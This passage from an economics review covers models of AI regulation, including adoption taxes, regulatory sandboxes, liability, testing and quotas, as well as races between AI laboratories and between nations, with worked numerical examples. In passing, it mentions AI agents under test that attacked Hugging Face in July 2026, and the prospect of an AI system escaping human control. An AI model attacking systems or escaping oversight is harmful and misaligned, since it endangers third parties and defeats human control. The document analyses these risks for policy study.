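Firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt too early because part of the damage falls on others. The government can correct this with a tax on use equal to the expected value of that part (equation 12):

tax = μλη × (D − P) × N / (ρ − gN)

As before, μλη is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector. D − P is the damage the firm does not bear.

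Suppose a sector would do damage of 3 and the firm would bear 1.73 of it. At the start, μ is 20%, λ is 5% and η is 0.5, so the chance of being trapped is 0.5% a year. With a 4% discount rate, the tax is about 45% of the sector's output from the new technology if growth is 2.6%, and 317% if growth is 3.8%.

These opening rates deter nobody, because the new technology is no better than the old one in the first year. The tax starts to matter when firms want to switch. At 2.6% growth, this firm would adopt around year 27 without a tax, about eight years too early. If no disaster has happened, the tax has fallen to 14% of output by then and falls to 9% by year 35, when the firm adopts and pays it. At 3.8% growth, the tax is still 73% of output when the firm first wants to adopt, around year 33.

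To set these rates, a regulator must know the damage in every sector, how much of it each firm bears, how likely each sector is to get stuck and how likely a disaster is. The tax also depends heavily on the discount rate. With 3.8% growth, raising the discount rate from 4% to 5% would lower the initial tax from 317% to 53%.

In theory, a tax that firms paid only after a disaster would work equally well. Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that firms would expect to pay it, because by then every firm that could stop using the technology would have done so, and the tax would no longer change anyone's behaviour.

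### One tax for everyone, or a sandbox

A single tax rate for all sectors requires less information than separate rates, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt AI. The firms that bear the least damage themselves still adopt first, whatever the rate.

In the earlier example, the social media platform should adopt around year 41 and the less harmful accounting firm around year 24. A constant tax of 18% of output would delay the platform until year 41, but also the accounting firm until year 43.

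A uniform tax can achieve the optimum if the sectors that do more damage also bear more of that damage. Without the tax, firms would adopt in the right order but too early, so the regulator only has to adjust one rate over time.

If sectors would adopt AI in the wrong order, Acemoglu and Lensman propose a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with damage below a set limit may adopt at any time, and the others may not adopt until a set date. If the limit is 2, which only the platform exceeds, and the ban ends in year 41, the accounting firm would adopt in year 23 and the platform in year 41. Both dates are almost exactly right. The regulator only needs to know which sectors exceed the limit and when to lift the ban.

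A single date does not suit every sector, however. A sector with damage of 2.5 should adopt around year 32, but this sandbox would make it wait nine more years. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that when firms bear less than the full damage, some sandbox is always better than no regulation, though not necessarily every sandbox. Combining a sandbox with a uniform tax works better than either alone.

### Making developers pay after the harm

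Under liability, a regulator doesn't have to forecast harm. After harm occurs, the regulator measures the damage, traces it to a developer and charges the developer for it. Guerreiro and colleagues show that liability gives developers the right incentives if developers pay for the full damage and agree with society about the risk, but the researchers expect neither condition to hold in practice.

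Suppose an algorithm is worth 10 to its users, who pay the developer that much, and has a 10% chance of doing 200 worth of damage to other people. The expected damage is 20, so nobody should release it. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would not release it. But if the developer cannot lose more than its revenue of 10, it expects to pay only 1 and releases the algorithm. A tax on expected damage, payable before release, would still prevent the release because it would take all the revenue.

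Full liability also fails if the developer is too optimistic. A developer that puts the chance of damage at 2% expects to pay 4 and goes ahead. The regulator could add a surcharge of 16, but it would have to know what the developer believes. Since more pessimistic developers face a lower surcharge, every developer would have a reason to exaggerate its fears. The 2024 working paper's formula for this surcharge covers the disagreement about harm to only one person, when it should cover harm to everyone.

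In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) takes a more favourable view of liability. His model has two competing designs of a technology. Researchers choose which one to improve, firms choose which one to use, and no one can tell whether a design is harmful until it is used. Different designs suit different sectors.

Suppose each advance in a design adds 1 to the output of a perfectly suited sector, and a harmful design does damage of 1.5 there. A harmful design is then worth −0.5 after one advance and +0.5 after two. Suppose also that both designs have advanced once and proved harmful, and that each has a 50% chance of advancing again when half the researchers work on it. The four policies in the model then give these results.

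| Policy | What happens | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on research | Firms keep using both designs as they are | −0.375 |
| Ban on adoption | Nobody uses either design | 0 |
| Tax equal to the damage | Firms use a design only if it advances again | 0.22 |
| Liability for the damage | The same as with the tax | 0.22 |

The ban on research does worst because it leaves the harmful version in use and stops the improvement that could make the technology worthwhile. The formula in Gans's appendix gives −0.25 for this ban because of an arithmetic error, but the error does not change the ranking.

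Liability does better than the tax when one design is known to be harmful and the other is untested. Gans assumes that the government can tax only proven harm, so the tax pushes firms towards the untested design, which may also be harmful. Liability covers both designs. If both have advanced twice and the untested one has a 20% chance of being harmful, 20% of sectors use the proven harmful design under the tax and 23% under liability, which is the optimal share.

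This advantage is small and comes from the restriction on the tax. Gans shows that a tax on expected harm, including unproven harm, also reaches the optimum under an additional assumption about how research effort produces advances. Guerreiro and colleagues allow such a tax, which explains much of their disagreement with him about liability.

His ranking also holds only if harm is moderate. If the damage in the example were above 2, a harmful design would not be worth using even after two advances, and he accepts that this strengthens the case for a ban. The same is true if damage grows with capability and exceeds output, as in the main version of Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Liability is useless against extinction because nobody would be left to pay or collect compensation.

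Liability can also slow innovation that does no harm. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. The figure doesn't measure how many of the missing inventions would have been dangerous.

### Testing and approval

Because of these problems with taxes and liability, Guerreiro and colleagues favour testing and approval, much as governments regulate medicines.

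Without regulation, developers test too little. For example, in a society of 100 people, each user might gain 10 from an algorithm while slightly harming everyone. Society should test the algorithm before general release if each additional user does more than 0.1 of harm per person, because the total harm then exceeds the user's gain. The developer counts only the harm to itself, so it would test only if that harm exceeded 10 per person. A regulator who can require a test and refuse approval closes the gap between these two thresholds.

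The regulator has less control over what developers build. In the 2024 working paper, the developer also chooses how far to depart from existing technology, and more novel algorithms are more uncertain. If risk after approval rises with novelty, the developer departs too far from it, because other people bear most of that risk. The developer has little reason to believe a threat to reject anything too novel, because once such an algorithm exists and has passed its test, rejecting it would forgo a net benefit.

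Testing can also justify developing more novel algorithms. In one of the paper's examples, an algorithm has a 90% chance of being harmful, and the possible harm rises steeply with its novelty. An unregulated developer chooses a novelty of 0.6. A planner who had to release the algorithm untested would choose 0.16, but one who could test it first would choose 10.7, because a harmful algorithm would never be released. This result requires a test that reveals all the harm and causes almost none. Tests of AI agents sometimes cause more harm than that, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

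A regulator must be able to run such tests and understand the results. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2024 count in which industry alone had built 71 of 81 large AI models and governments only two, so they call for heavy public investment in computing power and expertise. The regulator's task is harder if an algorithm harms its own users in ways they overlook, for example by exploiting poor self-control, because the price then doesn't reflect that harm and the regulator has to assess it as well.

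### Quotas for a regulator who knows less than the firm

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model a regulator who, as in their later work on speed limits, does not know how the developer will learn about the danger. If the regulator's own estimate of the danger stays fixed and the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, the policy with the best worst-case result is a fixed fee and a hard quota on development, with no further tax.

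Suppose, for example, that the gain from a safe technology equals the level to which it is developed. If the technology is harmful, the firm loses that amount instead, and society loses an extra 0.1 times the square of the level. A regulator who puts the chance of harm at 20% and doesn't care about fee revenue would set the quota at level 15.

If the firm privately learns that the chance of harm is 49%, it still expects a tiny gain from each further level, so it continues unless a quota stops it. By level 100, society's expected loss is 488, compared with about 11 under the quota. A tax of 0.1 per level would stop this firm, but not a firm that put the chance of harm at 44%. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a tax without a quota can lead to unlimited losses, because a firm may always be just optimistic enough to continue.

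The recommended policy does not tax further development below the quota, so the firm can respond to bad news. If the firm stops early, the regulator would want it to stop too.

The disadvantage is that even a firm that has learned its technology is safe must stop at the quota. If the regulator also learns, the best policy is to adjust the quota as its belief changes. In the example, if the regulator's estimate of the chance of harm fell from 20% to 10%, its preferred level would rise from 15 to 40, ignoring any benefit from waiting for more evidence. To adjust the quota this way, the regulator must be able to estimate the danger itself, observe development and enforce the limit.

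When a regulator learns slowly about AI's risks, a quota holds back technology that may be safe, whereas restricting AI only after someone proves harm leaves harmful technology in use.

### When early adoption helps the regulator

Early adoption can reveal harm sooner, but in Gans's model the government then responds immediately. In the earlier example with reversible adoption and a 40% chance that AI is harmful, adopting everywhere is worth 0.34. If the government needs part of the second period to withdraw harmful AI, each tenth of the period it takes lowers that value by 0.072, so the benefit disappears if withdrawal takes just under half the period.

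Safeguards that reduce the damage from each use make a slow response less harmful. If they cut the damage from 3 to 2, full adoption remains worthwhile in this example even if the government does nothing throughout the second period. As Gans observes, such safeguards can substitute for learning through early adoption. But they also raise the highest probability of harm at which the planner would adopt, from 49% to 66%.

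Early adoption hinders regulation when a technology becomes hard to replace. Gans gives the examples of petrol cars and nuclear reactors. People had known for decades that petrol cars polluted more than electric cars, but drivers began switching in large numbers only recently, despite some regulation. Light-water reactors became standard after the United States chose them for submarines, although heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer.

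Wide adoption also changes who wants to influence the regulator. *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, a 2024 paper by Callander and Li summarised by Guerreiro and colleagues, models firms that know more than the regulator about a new technology. Established firms profit from the status quo, so they share the regulator's interest in approving only innovations that improve on it. New entrants have no existing profits to lose and push for approval whenever it would benefit them. The regulator therefore finds it harder to get reliable information as competition increases, and approves fewer beneficial innovations.

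In that model, poor information delays good technology without letting dangerous technology through. But as AI spreads, using it becomes the status quo. Once most banks or hospitals depend on an AI system, the firms that know most about its faults also earn money from it, and they may resist its withdrawal. None of the adoption models discussed here includes this pressure, so they probably understate how hard it is to reverse adoption, even when the technical side is easy.

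### European rules in 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets different rules for different uses of AI, treating those in critical infrastructure, worker management and law enforcement, for example, as high-risk. Acemoglu and Lensman cite the original proposal as evidence that regulators can have some idea of where harm is likely. Their sandbox bars AI use in a whole sector until a set date, whereas the Act's high-risk rules impose conditions on use. These conditions raise the cost of using AI, as a sector-specific tax would, and may also reduce the damage it causes.

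The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these EU duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For duties originally due in August 2026, the shorter delay is 16 months. With Acemoglu and Lensman's starting figures, the chance of a disaster in that time is about 1.3%. A more likely harm is that employers and public authorities install systems in the meantime that are hard to remove. The delay could still be worthwhile if regulators use it to find out which uses are harmful, which they won't learn from postponement alone.

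The Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes. Its definition of a sandbox, quoted by Koh and Sanguanmoo, is a "controlled environment" for developing and testing AI systems, which is closer to the trial that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend than to what Acemoglu and Lensman mean by the term. Such a sandbox gives regulators information, but it does not keep high-harm sectors from adopting AI or set a quota for developers who stay outside it.

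The Omnibus adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. These resemble the adoption bans in Gans's model, which make most sense when the harm is known and exceeds any benefit. The regulator does not have to estimate a tax rate or wait for more evidence, but it still has to find the offenders. The bans target particular harmful uses and do not directly limit how fast AI develops or spreads elsewhere.

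## Competition between AI developers

The models of regulation above mostly describe a single developer. A developer with rivals has more reason to hurry, which it can do by putting more resources into capability, taking fewer precautions or releasing a product before testing is finished. Competition therefore affects both when AI arrives and how safe it is on arrival, and a change that brings AI sooner does not always make it more dangerous.

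### A race that rewards carelessness

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and M, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

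A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. M (the paper's μ) measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 1 and a small one if they range from 0 to 10.

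Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/M. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/M. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives

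s = M/(en)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With M and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. More rivals make a team less likely to win, which lowers the expected cost of being careless but not the gain. If enmity were 0.5, a race between two teams would be completely safe.

The next table uses the paper's formulas to show how the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know, with e at 1.

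| Teams know | M = 1, two teams | M = 1, five teams | M = 10, two teams | M = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

If capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but a close rival limits how careful it can be. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the capability gap. When e = 1, this is worth doing if the leader's safety exceeds the gap, so the leader keeps its safety no higher than the gap. Adding teams narrows the expected gap, so the leader takes more risk.

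If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the risks. A weak team seldom wins when there are many teams, so adding teams can make the race safer. With e at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk if M is above about 7.3. But at that value of M the risk with two teams is only 2.5%, so this is a weak argument for encouraging new entrants in a dangerous race.

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams can be safer when they know less about one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Their two firms can change speed at any time, so each can respond when the other pulls ahead. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot use information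 about the others to enforce restraint. Laboratories that release a series of AI models over several years are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, though the 2013 model fits better if one final project decides the outcome.

### Speed and safety from the same budget

Safety work also takes money, staff and computing power that a firm could use to go faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share of those resources into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

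A simplified reconstruction, not their own model, shows why. A firm that puts a share q of its resources into speed has a probability q of causing a catastrophe if it wins. The winner gains 1 if its AGI is safe. Every firm loses 1 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If the whole industry put all its resources into speed, AGI would arrive after one year on average. Firms discount future payoffs at 5% a year.

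Extra speed helps a firm in two ways. It brings forward the firm's own success, which is worth 1 − 2q once the risk of catastrophe is included. It may also replace a rival's success, which is worth 1 − q, because the firm would have suffered from a catastrophe in either case. With n equal firms, a fraction (n − 1)/n of the successes that it might replace belong to rivals. Each firm therefore raises q until

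2q = w(1 − 2q) + (1 − w) × (n − 1)/n × (1 − q)

The left side is what the firm loses by making its own AGI more dangerous. The weight w is the discount rate divided by the sum of the discount rate and the industry's yearly rate of AGI arrival. It is large when AGI would otherwise be a long way off. A single firm has no rival to beat, so the second term on the right is zero. Splitting the same resources among more firms increases that term, which raises both speed and risk.

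| Firms | Chance that AGI is catastrophic | Average wait | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives | Chance of catastrophe with twice the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 8.6 years | 0.77 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 21.4% | 4.7 years | 0.18 | 20.8% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 4.0 years | 0 | 25.0% |
| 6 | 28.5% | 3.5 years | −0.17 | 28.9% |

With six firms, each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI, but none wants to drop out, because a firm that left would give up its chance of the prize and still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, this may explain why some AI companies call for regulation while investing heavily in the race. A common limit would let each company slow down without losing the prize to a rival.

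Models differ on whether a higher risk of catastrophe discourages firms from racing, depending on how much a firm that falls behind still has to lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions under which firms deploy AI as fast as possible despite an expected loss. A higher risk of catastrophe makes that region larger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a high enough risk rules out endless racing. The first model gives almost the whole prize to the winner, so a firm that is about to lose has little left to protect. In the second, both firms earn profits throughout the race and would lose those profits in a catastrophe.

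In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer only below a critical number of firms, which is three in the reconstruction. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from AGI and hurries partly because it loses by waiting. More resources shorten the wait, so each firm can put a larger share into safety. With more than three, each firm expects a loss from AGI and has some reason to delay it. More resources bring that loss closer even if the firm slows down, so slowing down achieves less.

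The critical number of firms is 2 plus the ratio of the prize to a firm's own loss from catastrophe. If that loss were a tenth of the prize, the number would be 12. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between a few firms slightly more dangerous. The effect is small in this example, however, since doubling the resources of two firms lowers the risk by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with almost 10 points from merging them into one.

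An extra competitor can still make the race safer if it is much more careful than the others. UChicago Harris gives the example of a public AI project that puts safety first. If such a project had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it won, and it won a third of the time against three private firms whose risk stayed at 25%, the overall risk would fall to 18.3%. But a project that puts only 5% of its resources into speed would need two and a half times the private firms' combined resources to win that often.

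UChicago Harris also reports that such a public project would encourage private firms to be more cautious. In the reconstruction with three private firms, they become more cautious only if they share in the benefits of the project's success. Otherwise they speed up slightly, because the project is one more competitor.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also delay a release, because a firm may prefer to let its rival discover whether the technology is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing an AI product now and testing it for one period first. Releasing a product reveals by the end of the period whether it is harmful, and the firm can then withdraw it. Testing catches only some harmful products, and each firm keeps its test results private.

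Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI is harmful. A safe product earns 1 per period if it has the whole market, and a harmful one costs its maker 2. Releasing now therefore has an expected first-period payoff of 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2. The discount factor B is again 0.9. Assume for now that the two technologies are so similar that either both are safe or both are harmful.

The table shows one firm's expected payoff in two cases. In the first, tests are perfect and a firm that releases a safe product alone keeps 90% of the market when its rival enters. In the second, tests catch 80% of harmful products and the early firm keeps only 60% of the market.

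| This firm | Its rival | Perfect test, 90% share | 80% test, 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases now | Releases now | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Releases now | Tests first | 0.286 | 0.124 |
| Tests first | Releases now | 0.054 | 0.216 |
| Tests first | Tests first | 0.270 | 0.140 |

In the first case, safe AI is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 in the second period to a firm with the whole market. If both firms test, they split this and earn 0.27 each. A firm that releases alone earns 90% of the 0.54 minus the loss of 0.2, or 0.286. If its rival releases, a firm earns 0.054 by testing and 0.17 by also releasing.

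Each firm therefore does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. So both release and earn 0.17 each, although they would earn 0.27 each if both tested. They also expose society to a 40% chance of harm that testing would have eliminated.

With perfect tests, the gain from moving first is

B × (chance that both technologies are safe) × (k − 1/2)

where k is the share of the market that the early firm keeps. Here it is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.216, just above the expected first-period loss of 0.2. If the gain were between half the loss and the whole of it, the outcome would depend on what each firm expected of the other. Releasing alongside a rival halves the loss, so a firm might release only because it feared that its rival would. If the gain were less than half the loss, both firms would test.

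If the two technologies were independent, the chance that both were safe would be 36% instead of 60%, and the gain from moving first would fall to 0.13. Both firms might then release, or both might test. Similar technologies encourage early release because a firm whose own product is safe can expect its competitor's product to be safe too, so it has more to gain from taking customers first. Many AI products come from a few underlying models, so such similarity is likely.

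Similarity has the opposite effect in the second case, where tests are imperfect and moving first brings less advantage. A firm that waits while its rival releases learns for certain whether its own product is safe. It then enters only if the product is safe, taking 40% of the market, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.216. If neither releases, each relies on its own imperfect test and expects 0.14. A firm that releases alone expects only 0.124, so neither goes first. Together they earn 0.28 instead of the 0.34 they would earn if at least one released.

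Choi and colleagues find that when moving first is valuable enough to cause a premature race, greater similarity between firms' technologies makes the race more likely. Greater similarity also generally worsens the delay when firms wait for each other. For a given first-mover advantage, a higher probability of harm can lead firms to wait for each other instead of racing. At a still higher probability, all firms correctly avoid releasing early.

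The firms wait too long here only when judged by their own payoffs, which leave out most of the harm to society. In the second case, the chance of harm is 40% if both firms release early and 14.4% if both test first. The delay caused by the firms' reluctance to go first makes society better off if the damage exceeds about 2.2 times one period's total benefit from safe AI, including the benefit to customers.

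Competition also makes testing less effective at preventing harm. If one firm tested and released the product, the chance of harm would be 8%. With two firms it is 14.4%, because a harmful product reaches the market if either firm's test misses the problem. Sharing test results would remove this increase, since a warning from either test would stop both firms.

### When a later arrival is safer

In these models, the effect of a delay on safety depends on its cause. In the reconstruction, going from six firms to one more than doubles the wait for AGI and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 28.5% to 11.6%, because resources shift from speed to safety. But halving the resources of two well-funded firms lengthens the wait from 2.4 to 4.7 years and raises the risk slightly, from 20.8% to 21.4%. In Choi and colleagues' model, delay helps because the firms use the time to test. The 2013 race model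 does not include time.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety improves at a steady rate regardless of what the firms do. Danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety, so a pause always reduces it, although some risk remains until safety catches up. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and safety advances at half their top speed. If both firms keep pace with safety, profits grow by 5% a year without danger. Both do better by keeping pace with safety if racing carries a constant hazard of more than 5% a year. Either might still be tempted to race ahead, and at intermediate levels of risk, both firms racing and both keeping pace can each be an equilibrium. The assumption that safety keeps improving during a pause is optimistic if the laboratories that slow down also employ many of the safety researchers.

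*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the earlier scenario of 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe to three competing laboratories. If they share a limit on research that maximises their joint payoff, the period lengthens to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1%. At the racing pace, one extra month lowers cumulative risk R by about 0.083, which would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

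Delay lowers R this much because three-quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months of the racing schedule, so extra safety research can still reduce most of it. If the only risk were state risk, equal at every level, an extra month would raise R even with continued safety research.

The laboratories race because each gains from beating the others and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common limit to the first cause, the contest, averaging over the order in which the two causes are removed. This share is derived from assumptions, not measured. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces the assumed racing speed, and no strength reproduces it if the dangerous period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The contest's share would be 44% if full-speed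 development carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

UChicago Harris reports that rivals should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to caution. In Gan's model, they slow only partially, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all. If every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and they would also slow to the coordinated pace. Real open-source releases would have a weaker effect because they come with delays and leave some research private.

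Taking more care without slowing development lowers the risk, but by less than slowing down would. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the pace of development. Gan calculates that even if every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, five times the model's usual share, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

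## Rivalry between nations

A government can end the race between its own laboratories by slowing them all together, but foreign laboratories can carry on. Opponents of slowing down often argue that it raises the risk, because a less careful country then takes the lead.

An invented example shows when they are right. The home country has a 70% chance of being first to build a decisive AI system, and its system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the rival comes first, the risk is 20%. The total risk is

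0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%

If the home country slows down, its own risk falls to 6%, but its chance of leading falls to 40%. Total risk rises to 14.4% if the rival doesn't slow down. If the rival also slows down, so that its risk falls to 14%, total risk is 10.8%.

### What decides the answer

Three quantities account for the change.

| Effect of slowing down | Calculation | Change in total risk |
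|---|---|---|
| The home system is safer if it comes first | 0.4 × 4 points | −1.6 points |
| The lead may pass to a less careful rival | 0.3 × 10 points | +3.0 points |
| The rival eases off | 0.6 × 6 points | −3.6 points |

If the rival does not respond, slowing down still lowers total risk as long as the home country keeps more than a 50% chance of leading. If that chance drops to 40%, slowing down still lowers total risk provided the rival's risk falls from 20% to below about 17.7%. But the rival may instead see a chance to win and cut corners. If its risk rises to 25% as a result, total risk reaches 17.4%.

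The argument for racing also depends on the rival being less careful. If both countries started with a 10% risk, slowing down at home would cut the total risk to 8.4% even if the rival did not respond. Nobody has measured whether American or Chinese laboratories run the greater risk, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to an American company.

The example also assumes that the race ends when the first system is built. If both countries eventually build one, and each system carries its own risk whichever comes first, the total risk falls from 28% to 24.8% when the home country slows down. Slowing down then helps regardless of who leads. A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it, for example to prevent the rival from building a dangerous system or to show the rival how to build a safe one.

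### When waiting offers no protection

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains the starkest version of the case that states will race. Two states each decide whether to be first to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and yields V, of which the follower receives a share S. Otherwise both states suffer a loss of D. The expected payoffs are (equations 3 and 4)

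Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. In equilibrium, a state deploys as soon as V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 80%, S is zero and D is 1,000. The leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each state wants to lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. If D were 10,000, the losses would be 1,930 and 2,000, so leading would still be better by 70.

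Both states prefer mutual restraint to deployment as long as V is below

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

which is 262.5 when D is 1,000. They race anyway because the model compares leading only with following, never with an outcome in which nobody deploys. That is a reasonable description of the last days of a race, when a rival is about to deploy, but a poor one of the years before, when governments can still negotiate.

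The result changes once a state thinks that its rival might also wait. If mutual waiting has a payoff of zero, a state in the example should wait when it puts the chance that the rival deploys below 65%. A larger catastrophe makes restraint easier, and with D at 10,000 the threshold rises to 96.5%. The paper contrasts this result with an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race begins and cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage.

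The pressure to race also depends on harm crossing borders. If the deploying state bore the whole loss, a follower would lose nothing by waiting, and neither state would deploy until V reached 262.5. Many of the harms in the adoption models fall only on the country that deploys. If chatbots weaken schooling in one country, pupils elsewhere are no worse off, so one country's rush to adopt them gives others no reason to do the same. But an AI system that escapes human control could harm every country.

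A state that believes it is the safer developer has another reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of building a safe system at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the advantage of leading rises from 70 to 170 when D is 1,000. The paper calls the extra 100 a "saviour premium". This premium grows with D, so the government most afraid of a catastrophe may be the keenest to race. Both governments can believe they are the safer developer, but at least one of them must be wrong.

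Sharing the gains would weaken the incentive to deploy first, but in the example, the follower would have to receive at least 48.8% of the benefits for neither state to have a reason to deploy at an expected loss. The promise to share would also have to be enforceable against a winner that, under the paper's assumptions, dominates its rival in every field.

### When a pause serves both states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by letting each state choose between racing and pausing. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

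The players are a frontrunner and a laggard. A state that wins safely receives 1, and one that loses safely receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both states lose C. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, and a winner that paused has none. Each state's expected payoff is therefore

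(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is its own level of safety and r is the rival's, each equal to 0.85 for racing and 1 for pausing.

Racing while the other state pauses adds 0.15 to a state's relative capability. How much this raises its chance of winning depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If σ is 0.1 and the two states are otherwise equally capable, the chance rises from 50% to 82%.

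Let q be the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. A state should then pause if (equations 3 and 6–8)

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1, when the rival pauses

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1, when the rival races

For equally capable states with W at 1, these thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. If C is below 1.59, both states race. If it is above 8.86, both pause, whatever each expects of the other. Between the thresholds, it is an equilibrium for both states to pause and also for both to race, and the outcome depends on trust.

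When one nation is more capable than the other, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this world Subversion. Their other three are Preemption (both race), Trust, and Safe Harmony (both pause). The table shows results from their formulas, with the chance of catastrophe in brackets.

| Capability gap | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
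|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Preemption (15%) | Trust (0% or 15%) | Trust (0% or 15%) | Safe Harmony (0%) |
| 0.1 | Preemption (15%) | Preemption (15%) | Safe Harmony (0%) | Safe Harmony (0%) |
| 0.2 | Preemption (15%) | Subversion (5.7%) | Safe Harmony (0%) | Safe Harmony (0%) |

Closing a capability gap can therefore raise or lower the danger. At C = 2, narrowing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the risk from 5.7% to 15%, because the lead becomes too small for the frontrunner to pause. Closing the gap completely makes a joint pause possible, though not certain. At C = 5, going from a gap of 0.1 to none replaces a dependable pause with one that requires trust.

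Sharing safety knowledge can also backfire. Suppose joint research cuts the risk of racing from 15% to 5% without slowing anyone down. For equally capable states, the cost C above which each would join a pause rises from 1.59 to 6.77. Two states with C at 5 could have agreed to pause and faced no risk, but now they race at a risk of 5%. If they would have raced anyway, the research is worth having because it removes two-thirds of the danger.

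C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing the race. When W is 1 and C is zero, a government regards the two as equally bad and races. Describing a rival's victory as the end of everything has this effect, even though a defeated country still has a population and a future. If the loser shares in the benefits, so that W is 0.7, the thresholds for equally capable states fall to 0.81 and 5.91. Roussel and colleagues note that *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a 2024 article by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, also finds that a smaller winner's advantage favours restraint. So does greater technological uncertainty. With σ at 0.2 and W at 1, the thresholds are 0.76 and 2.16.

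The model understates what states lose by pausing. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk and no loss from the delay. If each state lost a tenth of the value of a safe win by pausing, the lower threshold would rise from 1.59 to 2.4. Each state also makes only one decision in the model, and both assign the same loss to catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see that cost as high. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed. These are good evidence of concern, but they do not show that any government's C is above 1.59.

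### Adoption as part of the race

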